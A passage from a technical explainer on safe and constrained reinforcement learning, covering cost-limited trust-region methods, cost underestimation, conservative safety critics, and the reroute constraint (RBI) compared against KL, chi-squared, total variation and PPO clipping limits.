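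Recovery steps can also keep an agent from reaching the best policy, as Wagner and colleagues illustrate with a small example. The cost limit is zero, and the agent can move to a second state where one action earns the reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy goes to the second state and takes the rewarding action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the costly action there, going there more often raises the cost, so recovery steps never increase its visits. If the agent initially goes there in 10% of runs, its return can never exceed 10% of the best possible.

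SB-TRPO, a method by Wagner and colleagues, has no separate recovery phase. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and it can use the rest of the allowed change to raise the reward. Requiring the full reduction would bring back CPO's behaviour. For finite problems with exact evaluation, they prove that any smaller fraction leads to the lowest possible cost and to the highest return at that cost. The practical version has only local guarantees, and they assume that violations during training do no harm.

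Milosevic and colleagues' C-TRPO builds the cost limit into its measure of distance between policies. According to *CSPO* (2026), it adds a cost-dependent term to KL(new‖old) and limits the sum. The added term acts as a barrier, so a step towards the cost limit increases this sum more than an equal step away from it, and the trust region contains only safe policies. If the policy becomes unsafe anyway, C-TRPO switches to recovery steps like CPO's.

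### What happens if the estimated cost is wrong?

All these methods act on estimated costs, so a policy that violates the limit can appear to meet it. Suppose the robot's true crossing rate is 25% and the limit is 20%. An estimate from 100 runs will be 20% or lower about 15% of the time.

More runs reduce this kind of error, but updates also introduce a bias, because reducing an estimated cost favours actions whose cost is underestimated. For example, suppose two routes each have a true cost of 0.2, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. If an agent picks the route with the lower estimate, that estimate will average 0.15, but the true cost will still be 0.2.

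*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why a small error can do more harm in the cost estimate than in the reward estimate. Very inaccurate reward estimates can still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly, but a cost estimate must also be on the correct side of a fixed limit. If the limit is 20%, the true crossing rate is 22% and the estimate is 18%, the penalty weight falls when it should rise. If the estimate stays four points too low, the weight will settle only when the true rate is 24%.

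Wu and colleagues tested this on SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that also learns from data collected by earlier policies. They compared its cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes, and found that it severely underestimated the cost and often violated the safety limit. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 1,000 episodes in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They found that both CPO and a more elaborate Lagrangian method consistently underestimated the cost.

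CPO is somewhat less exposed to a uniform error, because it takes the old policy's cost directly from the latest runs and uses learned values only to compare actions. Errors that differ between actions still push its updates in the wrong direction. In the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of the cost-advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, which caused the algorithm to take unsafe steps.

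### Overestimating the danger on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network called a safety critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore assigns a higher risk to actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried.

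The agent uses the critic both to update its policy and to choose actions. The policy update, which also has a KL limit, replaces the true cost advantages with the critic's higher ones. When acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate of the danger is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold becomes stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the permitted rate.

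With high probability, the failure probability of the new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate of the cost advantages. The last term is the amount by which CPO may exceed the limit. A large enough Δ cancels this term, but nobody can measure Δ without knowing the true costs. If the critic underestimates the cost advantages, Δ is negative and the bound gets worse.

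Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with comparable or better task rewards. CPO also came close to zero failures, but only later in training. With χ set to zero, the new method still failed quite often early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's initial errors. Early failures are unavoidable if the agent can learn what a failure is only by failing. Stricter settings of χ reduced failures but slowed learning.

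Wu and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty. They train several cost networks that differ only in their starting weights, and use the mean of the networks' estimates plus k standard deviations. If five networks estimate the robot's crossing rate at 14%, 16%, 18%, 20% and 22%, the mean of 18% is within the limit. Setting k = 1 raises the estimate to 20.8%, which is over the limit, so the penalty for crossing rises. With k = 0.5 the estimate is 19.4%, which is still within the limit, so the penalty falls.

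The full method, CAL, adds a quadratic penalty that keeps the policy close to the limit and reduces oscillation. As data accumulate near the limit, the networks agree more closely and the safety margin shrinks. The margin can be unreliable, however, because it depends on disagreement between networks that all learn from the same data and can share an error. In one Safety Gym task where costs were rare, the estimate was meant to be high but did not exceed the true cost early in training.

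Another correction, used by Gao and colleagues, is to store the unsafe states that the agent has visited and add an extra cost to similar states. Liu and colleagues calculate the average difference between the learned cost estimates and the costs measured in the latest runs, then subtract it from the estimates. This can remove an error that all actions share, but not errors that differ between actions. They call the method a heuristic because the average estimate and the average measured cost cover different states.

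### How much return does a cost limit take away?

In Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, simulated robots press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Wu and colleagues varied k between 0 and 2 on two of its tasks. With k at 0, there was no safety margin and the cost never settled below the limit, while too large a margin reduced the return. With a suitable k, CAL matched the return and safety of the best methods that use only fresh data, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training.

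CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, where the policy bids on behalf of advertisers and should meet each one's target for return on investment. The test covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks, with one policy update a week. CAL brought in the highest payments every week. In the last week, its payments were 2.4 times those of CUP, the next best method, and it violated fewer of the advertisers' targets, 17.3% against 19.5%.

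Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report returns and costs for 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All methods learned from fixed datasets, so the numbers describe the final policies and not violations during training. The table shows averages for six of the methods, on a scale where a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit:

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks over the limit |
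|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all the data | 0.47 | 2.36 | 17 |
| Imitate only the safe runs | 0.35 | 0.68 | 4 |
| BCQ-Lag (Lagrangian) | 0.56 | 3.15 | 19 |
| BEAR-Lag (Lagrangian) | 0.47 | 2.94 | 15 |
| COptiDICE (Lagrangian, with estimated state visits) | 0.48 | 1.78 | 12 |
| CORSDICE (their method) | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 |

The method with the highest average return exceeds the safety limit by a factor of more than three. CORSDICE stays within the limit on every task, but its average return is 0.16 lower. The difference depends strongly on the task. When a simulated point robot has to circle near a boundary, CORSDICE's return is 0.43 and COptiDICE's is 0.80, but COptiDICE exceeds the limit fourfold. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the returns are 0.98 and 1.01. Simply imitating the safe runs gives an average return only 0.05 below CORSDICE's.

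Much of CORSDICE's advantage seems to come from better cost estimates. A simpler version reweights each recorded action by how much more often the new policy chooses it, but does not account for how much more often it reaches each state. Kim and colleagues found that this version completely failed to satisfy the cost limit. They measured the same flaw in return estimates on three other robot tasks, where accounting for the change in state visits reduced the typical error by 70% to 92%.

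*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids such cost estimates in its practical algorithm. It uses a bandit algorithm to choose among a few fixed penalty weights, because Lagrangian methods on fixed data tend to oscillate or to learn policies with almost no reward. Two weights were enough for competitive results. For agents that learn by interacting with Safety-Gymnasium, Liu and colleagues report far fewer violations and smaller cost oscillations, with competitive or better returns.

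### Within the limit, but with a lower return

A cost limit does not prevent the return from falling. Suppose the robot knows its crossing rate exactly but overestimates the ramp because its only ramp run succeeded. A constrained method will then make it cross in exactly 20% of runs and take the ramp every time. This policy meets the cost limit, but the return falls from 0.607 to 0.516. If the forklift lane crossed the corridor instead, the resulting policy would always take the yard and the ramp, with a cost of zero and a return of 0.18.

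Overestimating the cost does not correct this mistake, because the robot has already crossed the lane when it chooses between the path and the ramp, and both options have the same cost from there on. CAL and the conservative safety critic make only the cost estimates conservative and leave the reward estimates unchanged. Overestimating costs may incidentally keep an agent away from unfamiliar actions, but it does not help when a familiar, harmless action has an overestimated reward.

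Some published results combine very low returns with low cost. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, BEAR-Lag incurred no cost when controlling a two-legged walker with a speed limit, but its return was 0.01, compared with 0.81 for imitating all the data. In Wu and colleagues' advertising test, one competing method brought in no payments in the third week, yet its violation rate was lower than in either of the first two weeks. Neither comparison establishes whether value errors or excessive caution about costs caused the low returns, and nobody could have detected a problem from the cost figures alone.

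## How can the update allow for errors in the estimated values?

The delivery robot, misled by an error in its estimated values, takes a ramp on every run after trying it only once. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018) derives an update, Rerouted Behavior Improvement (RBI), that keeps the harm from such mistakes small. RBI limits how far each action's probability can rise or fall relative to its probability under the old policy. These limits resemble PPO's clipping range, but they are hard constraints, and the paper justifies them by considering the errors in the estimated values.

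### How precise is the estimate for a rare action?

Suppose the agent keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, equal to the average return over the runs in which it took that action. Returns vary from run to run, with standard deviation σ(s, a). If the data contain N_s visits to state s, the old policy took action a in about N_s · β(a|s) of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average and the true value, is therefore

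σ(s, a) / √(N_s · β(a|s)).

In a state with 1,000 visits, an action with a probability of 25% has about 250 samples and an action with a probability of 1% has about ten. If their returns are equally noisy, the standard error of the rarer action's estimated value is five times as large. The return from the robot's ramp has a standard deviation of 0.4. Ten visits to the yard provide about one ramp run, so the standard error of the ramp's estimated value is also about 0.4, which is half the value of the path.

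### The improvement penalty

An imprecise estimate does no harm until the policy changes because of it. To find the cost of the change, let q(s, a) again be the estimated action value and let e(s, a) = Q_β(s, a) − q(s, a) be its error. The old policy's advantages average to zero under the old policy, so the new policy's expected advantage in a state equals Σ (π − β) · Q_β. Replacing Q_β with q + e in the performance difference lemma gives

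J(π) − J(β) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s) · [Σ (π − β) · q + Σ (π − β) · e],

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner sums over actions. If the new policy looks at least as good as the old one in every state, the first inner sum is never negative. The return can then fall by at most

P = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d_π(s) · Σ (β(a|s) − π(a|s)) · e(s, a).

Sarafian and colleagues call P the improvement penalty. An action contributes to P only if the update changes its probability, and an error shared by all the actions in a state cancels out. For the misled greedy robot, P is 0.713, and the ramp accounts for 0.648 of that. Subtracting P from the apparent gain of 0.286 over the old policy's estimated value gives the true loss of 0.427.

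For a given new policy, each term of the penalty has a variance of

[d_π(s)/(1 − γ)]² · σ²(s, a)/N_s · (π − β)²/β.

The last factor is the squared change in probability divided by the β from the standard error. Raising an action's probability by ten percentage points makes this factor 0.02 if the action started at 50%, and 1 if it started at 1%. The same shift therefore produces fifty times the variance for the rarer action. Summing the factor over the actions in a state gives the chi-squared divergence.

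The terms are not independent, since the same runs contribute to several estimates. But the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations, so keeping each term's standard deviation small also keeps the penalty's variance small. Sarafian and colleagues also give a lower bound on the variance, arguing that the errors are positively correlated. That bound can fail because β − π is positive for some actions and negative for others, so correlated errors can cancel.

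A more serious gap is that the calculation treats the new policy as fixed, even though the update chooses it using the same estimates. In the yard, the robot's ramp estimate is 0.8 too high if the single run succeeds and 0.2 too low if it fails, so the expected error is zero. But the greedy update responds differently to the two outcomes, and the penalty per visit to the yard is 0.72 after a success and 0.02 after a failure. The penalty therefore has a positive mean, 0.16, as well as a variance.

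### The reroute constraint

RBI controls the factor (π − β)²/β by requiring

π(a|s) = c(s, a) · β(a|s), with c_min ≤ c(s, a) ≤ c_max.

Under this reroute constraint, the factor becomes β · (c − 1)². A rare action now contributes less than a common one with the same probability ratio. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, the factors for all the actions in a state sum to at most 0.25, regardless of the number of actions. An action with 1% probability can gain up to half a percentage point, while one with 40% probability can gain up to 20 points.

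The constraint also reduces the bias that comes from using the same data to choose the policy and estimate its value. With these limits, the ramp's probability rises from 10% to 15% if its only run succeeds and falls to 5% if it fails. The average penalty per visit to the yard falls from 0.16 to 0.016.

For the whole route, a misleading ramp run now lowers the robot's return by less than 0.001, compared with 0.427 with the greedy update. If the ramp run fails, the return rises by 0.007, compared with 0.113 with the greedy update. Averaged over both cases, both updates have a return of about 0.612, but only the greedy update can cause a large drop.

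### Max-Reroute by hand

Among the policies that satisfy the constraint, RBI picks the one with the highest estimated expected advantage in each state. This is a small linear program, and an algorithm called Max-Reroute solves it by ranking the actions:

1. Give every action its minimum, c_min times its old probability. This leaves 1 − c_min to distribute.
2. Take the action with the highest estimated advantage and raise its probability until it reaches c_max times the old one, or until nothing is left to distribute.
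3. Repeat with the next-best action until the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the old probabilities of three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5, and the estimates rank the third action best and the first worst. After step 1, there is 0.5 left to distribute:

| Action | Rank | Old | Minimum | Maximum | Added | New | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | best | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
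| Second | middle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| First | worst | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The new policy is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The worst action is still the most likely because the other two have reached their maximum probabilities. No other policy within the limits has a higher estimated advantage, since any other allocation would leave probability on a lower-ranked action that could be moved to a better one.

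If the values are exact, this update cannot lower the return. The new policy's expected advantage in a state is Σ β · c · A. This equals the covariance between the ratio c and the advantage A, because A averages to zero under β. Max-Reroute never gives a better action a lower ratio than a worse one, so the covariance cannot be negative. With estimated values, the same reasoning shows that the new policy's estimated expected advantage is at least zero in every state, which is the condition for the penalty bound.

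Max-Reroute uses only the order of the advantages. Estimated values of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same policy as values of 1, 2 and 300. An overestimate has no effect unless it changes the order, and even then the limits cap that effect. With an exponential update, by contrast, an error of 0.8 in the ramp's estimated value could multiply the odds of choosing the ramp by about 3,000. Sarafian and colleagues suggest that relying on the order makes the method more resilient to estimation errors.

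An update that maximizes estimated value within fixed limits on the ratio of new to old probability also ignores the size of the lead one action has over another. A lead of 0.001 that is probably noise moves as much probability as a lead of 100. If two equally good actions each start at 50%, an update with ratio limits of 0.5 and 1.5 will always raise one of them to 75%, and which one depends on chance. Lazić and colleagues found that updates with a hard KL limit have the same weakness.

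### What the two limits prevent

The upper limit, c_max, protects against a rare action whose value is overestimated, but it also slows the discovery of a rare action that really is good. If the best action starts with a probability of 0.1%, it takes 16 updates to pass 50% with c_max = 1.5, and nine with c_max = 2. An action that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

The lower limit, c_min, helps prevent the agent from abandoning a good action because its estimated value is too low. If c_min is zero, one misleading batch can remove the action altogether, and the agent will then collect no more data that could correct the estimate. With a positive c_min, the agent still collects some data, but repeated mistakes compound. With c_min = 0.1, an action can lose 99.999% of its probability in five updates. If c_min is zero and c_max grows without bound, Max-Reroute becomes the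 greedy update.

### From single states to a full agent

Max-Reroute needs only the old probabilities and the estimated values in the current state, so an agent can run it each time it chooses an action. In the version that learns Atari games from its own play, Sarafian and colleagues use many actors to play the game and one learner to train a policy network and a value network.

Each actor loads a recent copy of the policy and value networks. In every state it visits, it uses them to compute the probabilities and values, solves the reroute problem, and acts on the solution with some exploration added. It also stores the solution in a memory of past experience. The learner trains the policy network to imitate the stored solutions by minimising KL(actor's policy‖network's policy), and updates the value network from the recorded rewards. The actors can therefore use the improved policy immediately,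 before gradient descent has trained the policy network to approximate it.

The limits in these experiments were 0.1 and 2, but they hold exactly only for the actor's solution. The learner is trained to imitate solutions from many moments, and training on some states also changes the network's probabilities in others. Two successive versions of the network can therefore differ by more than the limits allow.

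The actors also give a weight of 10% to the greedy policy, so that actions with almost no probability can recover. This breaks the upper limit for these actions, which matter most in the derivation. If an action with a probability of 0.1% is ranked best, Max-Reroute raises it to 0.2% and the greedy share then raises it to about 10.2%. The action's factor (π − β)²/β is then about 10,000 times as large as c_max = 2 alone would allow. The variance argument therefore does not cover this agent, however well it scores.

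### Does solving each state separately make a shift in visits harmless?

Trust-region methods need the new policy to visit much the same states as the old one. In the 2020 version of the RBI paper, *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Sarafian and colleagues argue that RBI does not need this, because it can maximise the improvement in each state independently, and doing so directly maximises the expected advantage over the states the new policy visits.

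With exact values, the claim is right about safety, because Max-Reroute's expected advantage is never negative in any state.

The claim about maximisation fails even with exact values, because the choice in one state affects how often the agent visits others. Suppose the robot's old policy still enters the yard in 10% of runs, but takes the path only 60% of the time once it is there. At the fork, the yard is then worth 0.504 and the corridor 0.6. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, Max-Reroute halves the probability of entering the yard to 5%. In the yard, it raises the probability of the path to 80%, which makes the yard worth 0.612 at the fork, more than the corridor. The best policy within the limits would therefore enter the yard in 15% of runs. In the 2018 version of the paper, the claim is only that solving each state separately maximises the surrogate.

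When values are estimated, a change in how often the policy visits each state can also make the update unsafe, because the improvement penalty weights errors by the new policy's visits. This is the chicken-and-egg problem that Sandhu and Parr describe. Solving each state separately does not correct the estimates in newly visited states.

The reroute constraint limits the shift, but the shift it allows grows with every step. If reaching a state takes ten particular actions in a row, each with a ratio of 1.5, the new policy can reach it 58 times as often as the old one. The variance of that state's contribution to the penalty grows with the square of its visits, so it can increase by a factor of more than 3,000 even though every ratio is within the limits.

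### The same limits in every state

The standard error depends on N_s as well as β, but RBI uses the same two limits everywhere. In the robot's data, the yard and the ramp both have an old probability of 10%, but the standard error is about 0.06 for the yard, which has ten runs, and about 0.4 for the ramp, which has one. If both look attractive, RBI raises both to 15% because their old probabilities are the same, even though the ramp's estimate is much less reliable.

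Fixed limits are partly defensible because errors in a rarely seen state have little weight in the penalty, as long as the new policy visits that state no more often than the old one did. They become a problem when it visits such states more often, and the reroute constraint controls that shift only loosely over long episodes.

Other methods use the number of visits directly. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) tightens or relaxes the limit on each change according to how many samples support it, while *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) copies the old policy's probability for actions with too few samples. But counting visits is hard when the states are images, because the same image seldom recurs. RBI needs only the old policy's probabilities, which a network can supply for any state.

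The limits also don't account for σ, the noise in the returns. The path's return is always 0.8, so one run is enough to learn its value, whereas learning the ramp's value takes many. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) included the measured variance in the error estimate of a related method. Their formula gives tighter bounds when returns vary little and data are plentiful, but looser ones when there are few observations. It brought no significant improvement in their experiments.

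### What else does the derivation assume?

The formula for the standard error requires independent returns. If an agent passes through the same state several times in one episode, the returns from those visits share most of their rewards. Sarafian and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first time an action occurs in a given state in each episode. Scholl and colleagues also assume independent returns for their error bounds, and they know of no way to apply the inequality behind these bounds to values calculated from an estimated model of the environment.

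Most deep reinforcement learning uses temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate from a few rewards plus the estimated value of the state that follows, instead of averaging complete returns. For this case, Sarafian and colleagues adapt a bound from *"Bias-Variance" Error Bounds for Temporal Difference Updates* (Kearns and Singh, 2000). One part of the bound is again proportional to 1/√(N_s · β). The other is a bias that shrinks with more passes through the data and does not depend on β.

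This supports the reroute constraint less directly than it seems, because the bound limits the largest error over all states and actions. In temporal-difference learning, the estimated value of a common action can have a large error because it depends on the estimate for a rare action that comes later. For example, overestimating the value of the ramp also raises the estimated value of entering the yard, even if the robot has entered the yard many times.

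The derivation also assumes a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. With a neural network, the errors also depend on how well the network generalises, so a rare action that it has seen in similar states can have a more accurate estimate than a common one.

Finally, RBI requires the old policy to be known. This is easy if a single known policy produced all the data, but the learner's memory also contains experience from earlier policies. An action that is rare under the current policy may have been common under earlier ones, so its current probability can be a poor indicator of how often it was sampled.

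Even an exactly known probability gives only the expected number of samples. In ten visits to the yard, there is a 35% chance that the robot never takes the ramp. It then has no data on the ramp, but the formula still gives a standard error of 0.4, and the reroute constraint would allow an increase to 15% if the ramp's default value were high. Using the observed frequencies instead of the true probabilities would avoid this, because an action the agent never tried would have a probability of zero and keep it.

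When the data come from people, the old policy can only be estimated from observed action frequencies. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that an algorithm with a safety guarantee for a known old policy keeps a weaker guarantee when it uses such an estimate. The weaker guarantee permits an extra loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded episodes. With 10,000 episodes, 50 states, four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a 5% setting for the extra failure probability, the extra permitted loss is about 3.5, compared with a largest possible return of 10. RBI has no such guarantee for a known old policy, so this result does not extend to it.

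When learning from recordings of human Atari players, Sarafian and colleagues train one network to predict the average player's actions and another to predict the returns that followed. They acknowledge that the second network may not converge to the average policy's true action values, although they found the error to be small in practice. The error arises because each return depends on how the player continued. If mainly skilled players choose a difficult move, the recorded returns will overstate its value for a policy that plays the rest of the game like the average player. More recordings of the same players would not remove this bias. If the move is common, the reroute constraint also allows a large increase in its probability.

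## Which constraints bound the damage that value errors can do?

The reroute constraint controls the factor (π − β)²/β, which determines how much the noise in one action's estimated value adds to the variance of the improvement penalty. This error factor can also be used to assess other constraints. Lowering an action's probability never raises its error factor above β, so the danger comes from making rare actions common.

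Suppose a state has two actions with old probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and only the rare action looks better than average. The table shows the most that one update can raise the rare action's probability under each limit. For PPO, it instead shows the smallest increase among the policies that exactly maximise the clipped objective.

| Limit | New probability | Probability ratio | Error factor | Updates to pass 50% |
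|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute, ratios from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.0025 | 10 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.05 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 7 |
| KL(new‖old) at most 0.05 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| KL(old‖new) at most 0.05 | 0.078 | 7.8 | 0.46 | 5 |
| Total variation at most 0.25 | 0.26 | 26 | 6.25 | 2 |
| PPO with clip range 0.5, exact maximisers | at least 0.505 | at least 50.5 | at least 24.5 | 1 |

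With 1,000 visits to the state and returns of standard deviation 1, the standard error of the rare action's estimated value is 0.32. Multiplying this by the shift in probability gives the typical error in the update's estimated gain from the action. This error is 0.0016 under the reroute limits, 0.08 under the total variation limit, and at least 0.16 for PPO's maximisers.

These limits are not matched in size. Sarafian and colleagues show that a total variation of 0.25 is the smallest limit that contains every policy the reroute limits allow. A clip range of 0.5 has the same two end points as the reroute limits. In other states, the KL limits are tighter than the reroute limits. If two actions start at 50% each, the reroute limits let one rise to 75%, but the KL limits stop it at about 65%. The reroute constraint is therefore strict about rare actions and fairly permissive about common ones.

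The KL rows also assume a separate limit in every state, whereas TRPO limits only the average divergence across visited states. With an average limit of 0.01, a state that accounts for 1% of visits could have a divergence of 1 if the policy did not change in any other state. The rare action's probability could then rise to 65%.

### What happens as the action gets rarer?

A different choice of radius would change the numbers in the table, but not how each limit behaves as the old probability approaches zero. Here is the largest error factor that each limit allows for an action with a given old probability, or the smallest among PPO's maximisers:

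| Limit | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reroute, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 0.00000025 |
| KL(new‖old) penalty, fixed temperature | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0023 | 0.000023 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL(new‖old) at most 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 41 |
| KL(old‖new) at most 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.46 | 24 | 2,400 |
| Total variation at most 0.25 | 0.125 | 6.25 | 625 | 62,500 |
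| PPO, clip range 0.5 (at least) | 0.125 | 24.5 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

The penalty in the second row uses the temperature at which an action with an initial probability of 1% ends up with the same probability as under the KL(new‖old) limit.

If c is the probability ratio, the error factor is β · (c − 1)², so it stays bounded as β shrinks only if the largest allowed ratio grows no faster than 1/√β. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this largest ratio under several divergence limits. A total variation limit of δ allows a ratio of 1 + δ/β, which grows too fast. A chi-squared limit allows 1 + √(δ(1 − β)/β), which grows just slowly enough. The paper also proves that raising one action's probability by a given amount causes the least divergence when all the other probabilities shrink by the same factor. The entries for the four divergence limits therefore hold for any number of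 actions.

### PPO's many maximisers

Suppose the rare action's estimated value is 1 higher than the common action's. The estimated advantages are then +0.99 and −0.01, because they average to zero under the old policy. Writing c₁ for the ratio of the common action and c₂ for that of the rare one, PPO's expected objective with a clip range of 0.5 is

0.0099 · [min(c₂, 1.5) − max(c₁, 0.5)].

The first term stops growing when the rare action's probability reaches 1.5%. The second keeps increasing until the common action's probability falls to 49.5%, which, with only two actions, puts the rare one at 50.5%. The objective therefore rises until the rare action reaches 50.5% and is flat from there to 100%, so every policy in that range, including the greedy one, maximises it exactly. With the more usual clip range of 0.2, the flat part starts at 20.8%.

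Once the rare action's probability exceeds 1.5%, samples of that action no longer push it up, but samples of the common action still do. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out more generally that clipping cannot entirely remove the incentive from the overall objective.

Sarafian and colleagues conclude that PPO's solution depends on the starting point, the form of the policy and the details of the optimiser. Some of their comparisons need a single solution, so they wrote a procedure that picks one. It raises each action with a positive advantage to its maximum ratio, then gives the remaining probability to the best action. With two actions, the result is always the greedy policy. The curve labelled PPO in their two-armed bandit experiments therefore shows a greedy update with a small minimum probability for each arm, and is weak evidence of how PPO behaves as people normally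 run it.

Ordinary PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps on each batch and usually stops well short of these maximisers. Raising the rare action's probability adds 0.01 to the objective per percentage point up to 1.5%, and only 0.0001 per percentage point beyond that. With softmax probabilities and a small step size, plain gradient ascent needs about 217 times as many steps to get from 1.5% to 50.5% as from 1% to 1.5%.

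This protection comes from stopping early, so it depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, rescales small gradients and can cover the distance much faster. A single large step can also land on the flat part, where no gradient pulls the policy back. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that an update can move arbitrarily far beyond the region where the gradient is non-zero, and that this can be irreversible.

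### KL(old‖new) lets untried actions in

KL(old‖new) weights each action by its old probability, so an action that the old policy never tried adds nothing to the divergence. The only cost of taking it up is the probability that the other actions lose. If the old policy is (1, 0) and the new policy gives the second action a probability α, the divergence is −ln(1 − α). A limit of δ therefore allows

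α = 1 − e^(−δ),

which is 4.9% for δ = 0.05.

Sarafian and colleagues use this example in the appendix to their 2018 paper, but they print the solution as e^(−δ), which would be 95.1%. That formula cannot be right, because a limit of zero would then let the policy switch completely to the untried action. Their conclusion still holds, because the untried action's old probability is zero, so any positive α makes the error factor infinite.

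A softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has almost the same effect. An action that starts at one in a million can still rise to 4.9% in one update. The exact solution under this limit has the form

π(a) = β(a) · λ / (μ − Â(a)),

where λ and μ are constants for the state. If the best-looking action is very rare, μ settles just above its advantage, so the denominator is tiny and the ratio is huge.

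### KL(new‖old) excludes them, but not by much

A fixed limit on KL(new‖old) keeps untried actions out, but that does not guarantee a bound on the error factor, contrary to what Sarafian and colleagues infer. An action with a small but positive old probability can still become much more likely. If the old probability is 0.0001% instead of 1%, the highest allowed new probability falls only from 5.5% to 0.64%, so the ratio of new to old probability rises from 5.5 to about 6,400.

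The reason becomes clear when the two divergences are written as averages over the new policy:

KL(new‖old) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a))

1 + chi-squared = Σ π(a) · π(a)/β(a).

The first averages the logarithm of the ratio, and the second averages the ratio itself. In the one-in-a-million case, the rare action contributes 0.0064 × 8.8 = 0.056 to the first sum and 0.0064 × 6,400 = 41 to the second.

A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL(new‖old), because chi-squared is at least e^KL − 1. This inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) gives both it and a stronger version. However, a small KL(new‖old) does not bound chi-squared unless something else caps the ratio. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) examines how the two divergences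 are related when the ratio lies between fixed bounds. If no ratio exceeds 1.5, chi-squared is at most 2.3 times KL(new‖old), but if ratios can reach 6,400, chi-squared can be more than 800 times as large as KL(new‖old).

If the estimated values of the actions in a state differ by at most R, the exponential update from a KL(new‖old) penalty with a fixed temperature T caps the ratio of new to old action probabilities at exp(R/T). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same bound up to a constant. The error factor is then at most β · (exp(R/T) − 1)², which goes to zero as β does.

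A fixed radius leads to the same exponential formula, but the temperature has to fall as the action gets rarer. In the example, it falls from the rare action's lead in estimated value divided by 1.75 to that lead divided by 8.8. Sarafian and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends on the size of the advantages and varies from state to state. The largest ratio rises from 2.7 at R/T = 1 to about 22,000 at R/T = 10. For language models, Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that combines chi-squared with KL(new‖old). With this penalty, the largest ratio is roughly 1 + R/T, or 11 at R/T = 10.

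### A bound that holds for any kind of error

Limiting the chi-squared divergence also protects against errors that the variance argument leaves out. For any errors e(a) in a state, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|Σ (π − β) · e| ≤ √(chi-squared) · √(Σ β · e²).

The left-hand side is the gap between the apparent and the true gain in that state. The last factor is the root-mean-square error over the old policy's actions. The inequality holds for biased and correlated errors and for every new policy at once, so it covers a policy that the agent chose because of those errors.

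With reroute limits of 0.5 and 1.5, the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.25, so the gap is at most half the root-mean-square error. In the case with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the gap can reach 2.5 times that error under the total variation limit and five to ten times under PPO's maximisers. Huang and colleagues use the same property to argue that chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the old policy to the new one.

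*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) controls this divergence through the variance of the probability ratio. The ratio averages 1 under the old policy, so its variance equals the chi-squared divergence. But the inequality applies to one state at a time, so errors in states that the new policy visits much more often than the old one did can still add up to a large loss.

### The price of limiting the ratio

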